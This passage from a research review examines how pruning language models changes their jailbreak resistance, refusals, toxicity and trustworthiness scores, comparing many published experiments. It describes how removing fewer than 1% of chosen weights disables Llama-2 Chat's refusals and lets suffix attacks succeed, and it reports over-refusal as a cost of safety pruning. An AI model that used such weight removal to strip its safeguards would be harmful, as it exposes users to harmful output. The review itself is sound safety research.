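| Version | Safe, no safety prompt | Safe, with safety prompt | RTE | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 5.4 | 13.0 | 63.9 | 33.0 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 5.5 | 12.2 | 66.1 | 33.6 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 5.3 | 14.8 | 69.3 | 33.6 |
| Wanda, 20% | 5.4 | 12.1 | 70.3 | 33.6 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 3.1 | 13.2 | 61.0 | 22.6 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 3.1 | 12.9 | 55.2 | 30.4 |
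| Wanda, 50% | 1.7 | 13.7 | 55.6 | 29.4 |

Without the safety prompt, pruning Vicuna to 20% sparsity changed its share of safe responses by at most 0.1 percentage points. At 50% sparsity, the share fell from 5.4% to 3.1% or less. With Wanda, the model gave about 38 safe responses instead of 122. Unstructured pruning at this level therefore weakened Vicuna's resistance to jailbreaks, though the dense model had very little to begin with. With the safety prompt, pruning made almost no difference.

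Incoherent responses probably don't explain all of the rise in Llama-2's share of safe responses after heavy pruning, because Vicuna lost ability at 50% sparsity but gave more unsafe responses. However, neither ability test measures over-refusal, so Llama-2 may just have declined more requests of every kind.

Li and colleagues designed a pruning criterion that keeps the weights whose inputs grow most with a safety prompt. Pruning Llama-2 to 50% sparsity this way raised its share of safe responses to 91.6% without the safety prompt, but ordinary compression doesn't select weights this way.

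Most of their paper concerns vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They tested five of these on three jailbreak benchmarks and always gave the pruned versions the safety prompt. Pruning each model with the three ordinary criteria gave fifteen combinations of model and criterion. At 20% sparsity, the share of safe responses, averaged over the benchmarks, rose in seven combinations, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. At 50%, it rose in eight and fell in seven.

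Individual models changed a lot but in opposite directions, so these results don't support a general rule that pruning weakens or strengthens safety. On FigStep, a benchmark that presents harmful requests as text in an image, pruning to 50% with Wanda lowered the share of safe responses from 82.0% to 57.2% for LLaVA-1.6 Mistral but raised it from 78.0% to 94.4% for InstructBLIP.

Li and colleagues also attribute some safety gains at high sparsity to lost ability. When they pruned Qwen2-VL to 50% sparsity by their own criterion, with a neutral prompt in place of the safety prompt, all its responses on FigStep were safe. But it answered only 68.9% of questions about text in images correctly, compared with 81.4% after pruning with the safety prompt.

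### Losses on broader trustworthiness tests

Pruning has a worse record on tests that cover more than jailbreaks. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three 13B models (Llama-2 Chat, base Llama-2 and Vicuna) to about half their size. They used magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda, always in the 2:4 pattern, and also tried quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

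The researchers measured general knowledge with MMLU and trustworthiness with DecodingTrust, a benchmark with eight dimensions. The table shows the change from the dense 13B model in points on a 0-to-100 scale, where a positive number is an improvement. For the base Llama-2 and Vicuna, it shows the range over the three criteria.

| Dimension | Llama-2 Chat, magnitude | Llama-2 Chat, SparseGPT | Llama-2 Chat, Wanda | Llama-2 base | Vicuna |
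|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −19.2 | −13.3 | −17.9 | −25.8 to −18.1 | −21.8 to −15.2 |
| Accuracy on adversarially altered text | +9.0 | +3.1 | +2.4 | −2.6 to +3.2 | +7.4 to +16.5 |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar styles and topics | −7.5 | −7.9 | −14.3 | −28.7 to −17.3 | −10.3 to −5.2 |
| Resistance to misleading examples | −14.3 | −16.8 | −16.4 | +6.6 to +9.3 | −24.0 to −0.1 |
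| Ethics | −40.2 | −14.8 | −31.8 | −22.9 to −13.0 | −9.2 to +22.3 |
| Fairness | −2.7 | +1.4 | +6.2 | −4.4 to +3.1 | +22.3 to +28.1 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −31.6 | −10.2 | −31.7 | −4.2 to +4.4 | +9.3 to +12.4 |
| Privacy | −6.3 | −7.2 | −14.7 | +3.9 to +10.1 | −14.2 to −10.5 |
| Rejecting stereotypes | −22.3 | −10.6 | −5.0 | +3.7 to +39.7 | −38.0 to +13.3 |

Excluding MMLU, pruning worsened 19 of Llama-2 Chat's 24 scores, compared with 11 for the base model and 12 for Vicuna. Llama-2 Chat, the model with the most safety training, lost the most consistently here but gained the most in the 2024 jailbreak experiment. A well-trained model can lose more on these tests, but the reversal also reflects much heavier pruning and different outcome measures.

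DecodingTrust calls some of its prompts jailbreaks. Those in the ethics tests, for example, tell the model that it is an immoral assistant and then ask whether a described act is wrong. A model fails by misjudging the act, not by complying with a harmful request. The toxicity tests are closer to a jailbreak because they include prompts written to get around the content policies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a chat model can do well on them by refusing. Llama-2 Chat lost 10 to 32 points on the toxicity tests, which suggests that some of its safety training stopped working.

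It is harder to tell how much refusals changed, because Hong and colleagues mark where a pruned model's refusal rate moved by more than 10% but don't give the rates in their main comparison. For many tasks, they also count a response as a refusal if it isn't one of the expected answers, such as "agree" or "disagree", so a confused response can count as a refusal.

The scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer in the tests on adversarially altered text, as a safe answer in the privacy tests and as recognition of an immoral act in the ethics tests. In the fairness tests, the researchers treated even failed answers as fair, so Vicuna's gain of 22 to 28 points in fairness may partly reflect questions it failed to answer.

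Their analysis of quantised models suggests one way that compression can make a model refuse less often. Llama-2 Chat, compressed to 3 bits per weight with GPTQ, responded to about 80% of toxic prompts, whereas less compressed versions responded to 10 to 60%. Its score for following instructions also fell from 7.00 to 2.89 out of 10. The researchers concluded that the model had begun to ignore its system prompt, which told it to avoid toxic content. Pruning could have the same effect.

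All the pruned models lost at least 13 points on MMLU, more than twice the 6.4-point gap between the dense 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 Chat. Quantisation to 8 bits, which reduces the model's size by about as much as 2:4 pruning, caused drops of less than 3 points on every measure. So the damage came from this kind of pruning rather than compression in general. The experiment can't separate a specific loss of safety from the general loss of ability.

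Hong and colleagues nevertheless say that 2:4 pruning gives a gain similar to the one in the jailbreak experiment. They appear to mean the improvement on text that someone has altered to mislead a classifier of sentiment or meaning. Handling such text is a different skill from refusing harmful requests. The dense 7B version of Llama-2 Chat also beat the 13B version by 9.1 points on the same test, so the improvement doesn't depend on removing weights.

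### How much of the loss comes from the 2:4 pattern

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (August 2026) compared pruning patterns on newer models in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*. They pruned Gemma 1.1 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with SparseGPT and Wanda, using unstructured, 4:8 and 2:4 pruning. The unstructured versions presumably have 50% sparsity, like the 4:8 and 2:4 versions. They calibrated the pruning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

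The researchers used four of the six dimensions of another benchmark, TrustLLM, and left out its safety dimension, which covers harmful output. Averaging their results over the three models and two criteria gives the following changes from the dense models, in percentage points:

| Dimension | Unstructured | 4:8 | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | −1.1 | −3.8 | −9.8 |
| Privacy | −1.0 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
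| Robustness | −7.6 | −9.6 | −13.4 |
| Fairness | −2.6 | +4.3 | +3.3 |
| Mean of the four | −3.1 | −2.6 | −5.8 |

Unstructured pruning lowered these models' ethics scores by about one point, while the 2:4 pattern lowered them by almost ten. The large ethics losses in the 2024 experiment may therefore be weak evidence about unstructured pruning. Robustness, however, fell substantially under every pattern. The robustness tests here included adversarially altered text as well as unfamiliar inputs, but again no requests for harmful help.

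The average over dimensions can hide large changes in individual scores. With Wanda and the 2:4 pattern, Llama 3.1's overall score fell by only 4.2 points, from 59.5% to 55.3%, but its fairness score rose from 36% to 72% while the average of the other three fell by almost 18 points. Given that drop, the higher fairness score probably reflects something that damaged models do, such as failing to state a preference, rather than a real gain in fairness.

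The results also differed by model. Qwen2.5's ethics score rose by about half a point after unstructured pruning and fell by less than two points after 2:4 pruning, while Llama 3.1 lost 15 to 22 points with 2:4 pruning. The researchers advise against using pruned models where trustworthiness matters. Their figures support this advice more clearly for 2:4 pruning than for unstructured pruning, and don't measure resistance to jailbreaks.

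Pruning to these sparsity levels can greatly reduce a model's general ability. *LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested Wanda and SparseGPT at 50% unstructured sparsity and with the 2:4 pattern. Llama-3 8B's MMLU score fell from 61.4% to 40.6% with unstructured Wanda and to 48.3% with unstructured SparseGPT. With the 2:4 pattern, it fell to about 28% with either method, little better than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A model this badly damaged would probably have problems with almost any behaviour, including refusal.

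Yang and colleagues also define a trustworthiness score, which combines accuracy on adversarially altered text with the truthfulness of answers to questions about common misconceptions. Neither part involves a harmful request. The score takes the compressed model's result on each part as a ratio of the dense model's, and then the quadratic mean of the two:

score = 100 × √((robustness ratio² + truthfulness ratio²) / 2)

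If pruning made a model 20% more robust but 20% less truthful, the ratios would be 1.2 and 0.8, and the score would be 100 × √((1.44 + 0.64) / 2), or about 102. The pruned model would rank above the dense one despite being less truthful. Comparing sparse and quantised models on this score therefore can't show which refuses more jailbreaks.

### Low toxicity from broken text

Incoherent output can also make a model look safer than it is. Xu and colleagues studied the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 and of Tülu-2, which is Llama-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They pruned each model with magnitude pruning, SparseGPT, Wanda and GBLM, which also uses gradients. With each method, they made six unstructured versions of each model, from 10 to 60% sparsity, and two semi-structured versions, for a total of 128 pruned models.

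The researchers measured toxicity by giving the models the beginnings of potentially offensive texts and having an automatic classifier rate the continuations. They tested bias by rating how respectfully the models wrote about different groups of people and by asking questions that invite a stereotyped answer. They also tested truthfulness, but they did not test jailbreaks or measure refusal rates.

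Perplexity rose sharply at 50% sparsity, but the share of disrespectful text fell. With magnitude pruning of Llama-2 13B, both toxicity and disrespect dropped almost to zero at high sparsity, because the output was no longer recognisable language and the classifiers rated it harmless. Tülu-2 produced almost no toxic text even before pruning, so this test could hardly have shown an improvement.

When the models had to choose between given answers, incoherent writing could not improve their results in the same way. In these tests, bias stayed about the same or increased as sparsity rose, except with magnitude pruning. The effects varied between groups with no clear pattern.

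For ambiguous questions, Xu and colleagues define bias as the share of answers that are stereotyped. Each question has three options, one of which is "unknown", so a model that always chose "unknown" would score zero, while one that guessed at random would score 33%. If pruning reduces a careful model's ability and makes it guess more often, its measured bias rises even though it has acquired no new prejudice.

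In their sweep, all four criteria had significantly increased Llama-2 13B's perplexity by the time sparsity reached 30%, but the pruned models began to behave much differently from the dense models only at around 40%. They found no comparable shift in toxicity or bias at 10 to 20% sparsity, the range where Llama-2 Chat refused more jailbreaks. That agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5's compliance with bare harmful requests changed little at 20%.

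### Claims that rest on citations

Some recent papers state, without testing it, that pruning degrades safety. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a survey of models that run on local devices, argues that pruning makes models significantly more susceptible to jailbreaks. Its experiments compare full-precision models with 4-bit quantised ones and include no pruned models.

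The survey gives three explanations for the supposed loss of safety. The first is that pruning breaks up a small network of weights responsible for safety. The survey cites an experiment by Wei and colleagues, which shows that removing a few well-chosen weights can disable refusals. But the survey also claims that ordinary pruning treats those weights as unimportant and removes them, and that claim needs its own test.

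It also argues that pruned attention layers lose safety instructions given early in a conversation. For the resulting attacks, it cites a study of key-value cache compression, which shrinks the stored record of earlier text while a model runs but doesn't remove weights.

Huang and colleagues cite *Pruning for Protection* for the third explanation, that pruning distorts the internal representation of harmful requests, but that paper reported more refusals after pruning. Li and colleagues make a similar mistake when they cite it for the claim that magnitude pruning significantly reduces safety, although its main experiment used Wanda. The decline at 30% sparsity might support a narrower claim, but neither group limits its statement in that way.

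The survey's quantisation results also show no consistent loss of jailbreak resistance. After conversion to 4 bits, resistance rose by ten points for Granite 4.1 and Phi-3.5 mini, fell by ten for Gemma 2, and stayed the same for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2.

### Results by sparsity, pattern and outcome

The table below compares these results with the earlier ones. "Default" means that the researchers didn't specify which layers they pruned but used standard methods, which normally prune all linear layers.

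| Study and models | Sparsity | Pattern | Layers | Outcome measured | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues, Llama-2 Chat 7B | 10–20% | Unstructured | Attention | Refusals of jailbreak templates | More refusals |
| Hasan and colleagues, Llama-2 Chat 7B | 30% | Unstructured | Attention | Refusals of jailbreak templates | Fewer refusals |
| Egashira and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | Unstructured | All linear | Compliance with bare harmful requests | No clear change |
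| Li and colleagues, Llama-2 Chat 7B | 20% | Unstructured | Default | Safe responses to jailbreak templates | Up 1.6 to 4.7 points |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-2 Chat 7B | 50% | Unstructured | Default | Safe responses to jailbreak templates | Up 3.8 to 5.7 points, with lost ability |
| Li and colleagues, Vicuna 1.5 7B | 20% | Unstructured | Default | Safe responses to jailbreak templates | No change |
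| Li and colleagues, Vicuna 1.5 7B | 50% | Unstructured | Default | Safe responses to jailbreak templates | Down 2.3 to 3.7 points |
| Li and colleagues, five vision-language models | 20% and 50% | Unstructured | Default | Safe responses on image and text jailbreaks | Mixed |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama-2 and Tülu-2 | 10–60% | Unstructured | Default | Toxicity of continued text | Lower at high sparsity, as text broke down |
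| Xu and colleagues, Llama-2 and Tülu-2 | 10–60% | Unstructured | Default | Bias in chosen answers | Mostly unchanged or higher |
| Hong and colleagues, Llama-2 Chat 13B | 50% | 2:4 | Default | Eight trustworthiness dimensions | Worse on 19 of 24 scores |
| Lin and colleagues, three 7B–8B models | Presumably 50% | Unstructured | Default | Ethics, privacy, robustness, fairness | Down 3.1 points on average |
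| Lin and colleagues, three 7B–8B models | 50% | 2:4 | Default | Ethics, privacy, robustness, fairness | Down 5.8 points on average |

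## Experiments on which weights are removed

Pruning's effect on a model's safety can depend greatly on which weights are removed, even when the number removed is the same. Researchers have shown this by removing weights chosen for their role in refusals or in harmful answers. Ordinary compression doesn't select weights by these roles, but the experiments are still relevant to it because Wanda and SparseGPT also use sample texts to choose which weights to remove.

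### Removing the weights that refusals depend on

Wei and colleagues ranked Llama-2 Chat's weights twice, once for refusals and once for ordinary answers, using a score called SNIP. SNIP uses gradients to estimate how much the model's probability of giving a certain response would change if a weight were set to zero.

Removing the weights that scored highest for refusal eliminated refusals in the 7B model, but it also cut average accuracy on six standard tests from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, since three of the tests have two options per question and three have four. The model had stopped working, and keyword scoring can count even a nonsensical response as a successful attack.

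The researchers therefore looked for weights that ranked high for refusals but were not among the most important for ordinary answers. Removing only those had a much more specific effect. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Model | Weights removed | Plain requests answered | Suffix attacks succeeding | Decoding attacks succeeding | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 0.86 | 6 | 97 | 89 | 58 |
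| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 2.41 | 92 | 97 | 95 | 51 |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 0.93 | 16 | 92 | 91 | 60 |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 1.72 | 96 | 98 | 92 | 54 |

The 7B model that lost 2.41% of its weights answered nearly every harmful request. Its accuracy fell by 7 points, about a third of the unpruned model's margin over guessing, so its general ability also suffered.

The models that lost less than 1% of their weights are more informative. The 7B version kept its full accuracy and still refused 94% of plain harmful requests, yet almost every suffix attack worked on it. The same suffixes never worked on the dense 13B model, but they worked 92% of the time after 0.93% of its weights were removed. A pruned model can therefore look safe on plain requests after it has lost most of its resistance to jailbreaks. Egashira and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 complied with about as many plain requests at 20% sparsity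 as before pruning, but this is limited evidence about its resistance to jailbreaks.

Ordinary pruning doesn't necessarily remove the same weights, though some later papers assume it does. The selected weights only had to rank outside the top few per cent in importance for ordinary answers. Such a weight can still rank well above the bottom fifth or even the bottom half, in which case pruning to 20% or 50% sparsity would keep it. One could directly count how many of these weights ordinary Wanda or SparseGPT removes at a given sparsity.

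### Removing the least important weights, and removing weights at random

Wei and colleagues also did the opposite, removing the weights that scored lowest for refusal. They pruned all linear layers at a range of sparsity levels, repeated each run with three random seeds, and kept only models whose average accuracy stayed above 50%. On the 7B model, removing these weights slightly improved resistance to decoding and suffix attacks, whether the weights were ranked by SNIP or by Wanda.

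The Wanda version of this experiment is close to ordinary compression. It removes the weights with the lowest Wanda scores, as usual, but calibrates on refusals instead of web text and measures activations only on the model's responses. The improvement on the 7B model suggests that pruning with suitable calibration data can preserve jailbreak resistance or raise it a little.

On the 13B model, however, removing the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made decoding attacks more successful. Removing those with the lowest SNIP scores still helped slightly at some sparsity levels. The paper is inconsistent about which ones, since the improvement is above 40% sparsity according to the text but below 40% according to a caption. So calibrating on refusals does not reliably protect them, even within one family of models.

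The suffix results also need some caution because the researchers computed the suffixes in advance and did not search for new ones on each pruned model. If an old suffix stops working, the model may have become more resistant, or the suffix may no longer fit its weights.

As a control, they removed weights at random from the 7B model. Average accuracy fell below 50% after they removed only 10% of the weights, and the model also became noticeably less safe. They plotted only models with accuracy above 50%, so safety seems to have declined before the model was badly damaged.

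In this control, removing weights at random made jailbreaks more successful. Zeroing weights is therefore not protective in itself, and the choice of weights has to be part of the explanation for the gain in resistance that Hasan and colleagues found. The result counts against the idea that jailbreaks depend on a delicate response to unusual text, which almost any disturbance of the weights would upset. If that were the reason for the gain, random removal should also have made jailbreaks less successful.

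The control has a limitation, though, because removing 10% of the weights at random is not a small disturbance. Suppose a layer's weights follow a bell curve around zero, and its inputs are uncorrelated and equally large. The squared error in the output is then proportional to the sum of the squared weights removed:

smallest 10% of weights: about 0.05% of the total

random 10% of weights: about 10% of the total

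Random removal would cause nearly 200 times the squared error of magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. The real ratio will differ, but a large gap is consistent with Hasan and colleagues' experiment, in which Wanda pruning at 10% barely changed Llama-2's benchmark scores. A fairer control would add random changes to the weights until the output error matched that of Wanda. Without it, many small disturbances might also improve jailbreak resistance slightly. Not all of them do, because removing less than 1% of the weights left accuracy intact but destroyed jailbreak resistance.

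### Removing weights tied to unsafe answers

Pruning can also target harmful answers. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) cut Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2's share of unsafe responses from 22.8% to 1.2%. Ordinary Wanda pruning of the same model's attention layers had hardly changed its refusals.

The researchers first collected the model's own responses to harmful prompts and had Llama Guard 4 label them as safe or unsafe. They grouped similar responses and kept 32 representative examples of each kind. For each weight, they then computed Wanda's score on the unsafe responses and on the safe ones, ignoring the prompts, and took the ratio:

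I_ij = S_ij (unsafe) / (S_ij (safe) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with a high ratio is more active in unsafe answers than in safe ones. Both scores contain the same absolute value |W_ij|, which nearly cancels if Wanda's usual definition applies. The ratio then depends mostly on the input, so all weights that multiply the same input get similar scores. The method should therefore remove many weights from the same columns of a matrix, whereas ordinary unstructured pruning spreads its zeros more widely.

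The researchers next used two kinds of search to decide which matrices to prune. The simpler one, a greedy search, removed 10% of the weights from the matrix with the highest overall score, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until the model had lost at least 3% of its weights. The other, a beam search, followed five candidate models at a time and kept those that best preserved safe responses while making unsafe ones less likely. The printed formula reverses this preference, presumably because of a sign error. The researchers then chose the final version using separate validation data.

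Spreading the removals evenly worked much worse than either search. Removing 3% of the weights this way in one pass left 11.2% of the responses unsafe and cut the utility score from 8.07 to 2.70 on a scale of 1 to 10. The greedy search left 1.7% unsafe with a utility score of 6.96, and the beam search left 1.2% unsafe with a score of 7.13. All three versions used the same kind of importance score, so the difference must come largely from where in the model they applied it.

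The beam search removed few weights compared with ordinary compression. It pruned 27 matrices in Mistral 7B, 18 in attention layers and 9 in MLP layers. If it pruned each matrix once, it removed about 1.2% of the weights in the model's linear layers. Pruning 20% of the attention weights with ordinary Wanda removes more than three times as many.

The researchers applied the beam search to two larger Mistral models and to three models from other families, all released in 2023 or 2024. Unsafe responses are to harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The test for over-refusal used harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. Each cell gives the figure before and after pruning:

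| Model | Unsafe responses (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Utility (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 22.8 → 1.2 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12B | 24.2 → 4.3 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral Small, 23B | 15.8 → 3.8 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 8.0 → 0.7 | 40.2 → 43.0 | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.7 → 1.0 | 42.5 → 65.0 | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO version | 20.2 → 3.7 | 43.0 → 24.3 | 8.61 → 7.13 |

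Unsafe responses fell in every model, but so did utility, and five of the six models refused more harmless prompts. In Mistral 7B, over-refusal doubled. Its refusal rate on HarmBench requests rose 37.5 points, from 55.7% to 93.2%, while unsafe responses fell by only 21.6 points. If the researchers identified refusals in the same way for both figures, at least 15.9 points of the new refusals replaced responses that had not counted as unsafe, so much of the change was a greater tendency to refuse overall.

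Over-refusal is common with this method but apparently not inevitable. Fine-tuning had damaged the safety training of the SimPO version of Llama 3, and after pruning the model gave fewer unsafe responses and also refused fewer harmless prompts.

Mistral 7B also became more resistant to jailbreaks. Si and colleagues tested it with GCG and three other automated attacks, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by mutation and recombination. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly.

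| Attack on Mistral 7B | Success before pruning (%) | Success after pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.2 | 17.5 |
| AutoDAN | 45.7 | 0.7 |
| PAIR | 54.0 | 21.8 |
| TAP | 51.2 | 13.5 |

These attacks are described as targeting the original Mistral model. If the researchers optimised the prompts against that model and then tried them on the pruned one, an attacker who optimised prompts against the pruned model might succeed more often.

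Llama Guard 4 also had two roles in this experiment. It labelled the responses that determined which weights to remove, and it later judged whether the pruning had worked. According to figures the paper cites from Meta, its developer, it detects only 69% of unsafe responses. Pruning could in principle have shifted the model towards harmful answers that the classifier misses, but this probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because outright refusals also rose.

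### A different objective for SparseGPT

A change in the criterion can also affect safety when nobody designed it for that purpose. Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, modified SparseGPT to limit the stereotyping that pruning can introduce. They calibrated it on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. With X₀ and X₁ as a layer's inputs for the two sentences, the modified method minimises:

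½ ‖WX₀ − W̃X₀‖² + ½ ‖WX₁ − W̃X₁‖² + ‖W(X₀ − X₁) − W̃(X₀ − X₁)‖²

W̃ is the pruned and adjusted matrix. The first two terms preserve the layer's output for each sentence, as SparseGPT does. The third preserves the difference between the outputs. It is zero if pruning shifts both outputs by the same amount and large if pruning shifts them in opposite directions. The third term affects both which weights are removed and how the remaining ones are adjusted.

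The researchers compared the two methods on HarmBench and used a small version of Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses:

| Model | Unsafe with SparseGPT (%) | Unsafe with Debias-SparseGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 51.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.5 | 2.5 |

In this study, a 1:4 pattern means that one in every four weights is zero, so the models had 25% sparsity. In the more common notation, the first number counts the weights kept, so this pattern would be written 3:4, and 1:4 would mean 75% sparsity.

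All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each model was tested on 200 prompts. If so, the margins of error for the three differences are about 8, 10 and 4 points, so no single difference is conclusive. Together they are more persuasive, because all three models gave fewer unsafe responses with the modified method.

The comparison is a fairly clean test of the criterion for choosing weights, since the two versions of each model had the same sparsity, pattern and calibration text. The extra term concerns stereotypes, but it seems to have changed how often the models gave harmful answers. The comparison has no dense models, so it can't show whether either method made a model safer or less safe than before pruning. It also used plain harmful requests without jailbreaks.

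### Pruning combined with fine-tuning

The gains are harder to attribute when researchers train a model as well as pruning it. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) temporarily switch off the neurons on which a model's refusals depend most. They do this in stages while fine-tuning the rest of the model to prefer safe answers over harmful ones, so that other parts learn to produce refusals. At the end they restore all the neurons. The finished model is therefore not pruned, and the temporary removal is structured because it takes out whole neurons.

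They tested the method on four models with ten ways of rewording harmful requests, such as role-play or false claims of authority. These are the average attack success rates, with over-refusal on 100 harmless prompts that contain alarming words:

| Model | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Over-refusal before (%) | Over-refusal after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.6 | 13.2 | 2 | 4 |
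| Llama 3 8B | 48.3 | 17.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1 | 33.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.8 | 27.2 | 3 | 1 |

These models improved without the increase in over-refusal that Si and colleagues found in most of theirs. However, the training data included 150 prompts from the same collection as the 100 harmless test prompts, so the models had been trained on similar cases.

Fine-tuning on a thousand examples of safe and unsafe answers could reduce jailbreaks even without switching off any neurons. Circuit Breaker, another defence, fine-tunes the model to disrupt harmful output and doesn't use this kind of pruning. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered average attack success to 16.1%, slightly below the 17.8% for Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's method.

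The two defences differed much more when an attacker removed neurons from the finished model. On a scale from 0 (no useful harmful content) to 1 (the most), one such attack scored 0.84 on the original Llama 3, 0.79 on the Circuit Breaker version and 0.03 on the new one. The temporary pruning therefore probably helps more against tampering with the weights than against jailbreak prompts. The same attack scored between 0.50 and 0.89 on the four original models, which suggests that refusals still depend on small parts of the network in models newer than Llama-2.

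### What calibration text can miss

C4, the usual calibration text, probably contains few refusals, and it lacks the markers that frame a user's message in a chat. Wanda still keeps some of the weights used in refusals, because understanding a request and writing a grammatical reply rely on abilities that are also used to process web text. But it can remove weights whose inputs are large mainly when the model is refusing, as it removed the 0.9 in the earlier four-weight example.

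A small number of refusals in the calibration data could make a large difference to such a weight. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an input has the value 5 on every token of a refusal and 0.1 on all other tokens. If refusals make up a share f of the calibration text, the input's typical size, which determines the Wanda score, is:

√(f × 5² + (1 − f) × 0.1²)

Without any refusals, this is 0.1. If refusals make up 1% of the text, it is 0.51, so the weight's score is five times as high. In the standard calibration set, 1% is about 2,600 tokens, or fifteen full refusal examples of the average length that Wei and colleagues used. It is unknown how many inputs in a real model behave like this, and these values are more extreme than one should expect.

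Studies of calibration data have mostly measured things other than jailbreak resistance. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* that the broad 2023 study by Williams and Aletras compared only sources of pretraining text, so refusals were outside its scope. They also mention a 2024 method by Ji and colleagues in which the model generates its own calibration text. An aligned chat model might produce some refusals if prompted suitably, but a method that aims to preserve general performance wouldn't necessarily include such prompts.

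Proskurina and colleagues showed how much a narrow behaviour can depend on the calibration text even when average ability does not. They pruned Qwen2.5 7B to the 2:4 pattern with their modified SparseGPT. They calibrated each version on the same 256 chat dialogues plus sentence pairs about a different topic. They measured general knowledge with MMLU and stereotyping with UnQover, a set of questions for which the correct response is that the text doesn't give the answer.

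| Topic of the sentence pairs | MMLU (%) | UnQover (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 56.9 | 36.2 |
| Race | 57.4 | 41.2 |
| Religion | 57.0 | 52.5 |

MMLU scores varied by half a point across the three models, while UnQover scores varied by more than 16 points. Someone who checked only general knowledge would have judged the models equivalent. UnQover does not test refusal, but it too gives higher scores to models that decline to give an answer the question suggests, so refusals could plausibly be similarly sensitive.

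Adding chat dialogues also helped. With ordinary SparseGPT and the 2:4 pattern, adding 256 dialogues to the full set of sentence pairs raised Qwen2.5's MMLU score from 50.4% to 53.8% and its UnQover score from 28.5% to 42.5%. With the modified method, however, the UnQover score peaked at 50.3% with 64 dialogues and was 48.0% with 1,024.

A simple classifier can often tell from a language model's internal activations whether a statement is true, which is another property that standard benchmarks don't measure. Fu and colleagues found that pruning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 50% unstructured sparsity with Wanda made such classifiers less accurate on all the sets of statements they tried. They proposed adding questions about common misconceptions to the usual C4 calibration text, reasoning that calibration data should exercise the ability one wants to keep.

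They first tried removing fewer weights from the layers where true and false statements were easiest to tell apart, and more from the others. The classifiers then did worse than after uniform pruning, apparently because this scheme had removed important weights from earlier layers, on which the protected ones depended. Sparing the layers where a behaviour such as refusal is most visible may therefore fail to preserve it.

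Si and colleagues are one of two groups that varied the calibration data and measured harmful responses directly. They changed the number and length of the examples used to find weights tied to unsafe answers. With 32 examples of each kind, 2.2% of Mistral's responses to HarmBench were unsafe, and with 256, 7.0% were. The figure was 5.3% with 25 tokens per response, 2.2% with 50 and 3.8% with 100. Two runs with apparently identical settings gave 1.7% and 2.2%, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the rise to 7.0% is probably real. However, the test used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, and the method was designed to make models safer.

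Wei and colleagues measured jailbreak success after removing the weights with the lowest scores for refusal from Llama-2 Chat 7B. They tried two sets of calibration responses to the same harmful requests, one with the model's complete refusals and the other with only the opening judgement, such as an apology. The shorter responses changed the success of both suffix and decoding attacks more, although the model still declined nearly all plain requests up to about 55% sparsity. The calibration text alone can therefore alter jailbreak resistance without visibly affecting plain refusals. Both sets consisted of refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how either would compare with the web text that developers normally use.

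## What changes inside a pruned model

Hasan and colleagues attribute Llama-2 Chat's extra refusals to regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data so that it does better on unfamiliar data. On this view, pruning removes weights that hold such patterns, so the model's safety training works more reliably on prompts unlike its training examples.

Two other explanations fit the same refusal counts. Pruning may leave the model less able to follow an elaborate template, so that it drops the role and refuses the request underneath. Or pruning may make the model readier to refuse requests of any kind. For the losses at higher sparsity, the usual explanation is damage: pruning removes or distorts weights that refusals depend on. These explanations make different predictions:

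| Explanation | Harmful requests after pruning | Harmless requests after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | More refusals of unfamiliar wording, little change for plain requests | No extra refusals, even inside a jailbreak template |
| Weaker response to templates | More refusals, above all with the most elaborate templates | The model answers but drops the role more often |
| General shift towards refusing | More refusals of every kind, above all of borderline requests | More refusals |
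| Damage to refusal weights | Fewer refusals as sparsity rises | Fewer refusals or no change |

Hasan and colleagues looked for evidence inside the model. They ran three analyses on Llama-2 Chat and a fourth on simple regression models. They did not test harmless requests, although doing so could have distinguished between the first three explanations.

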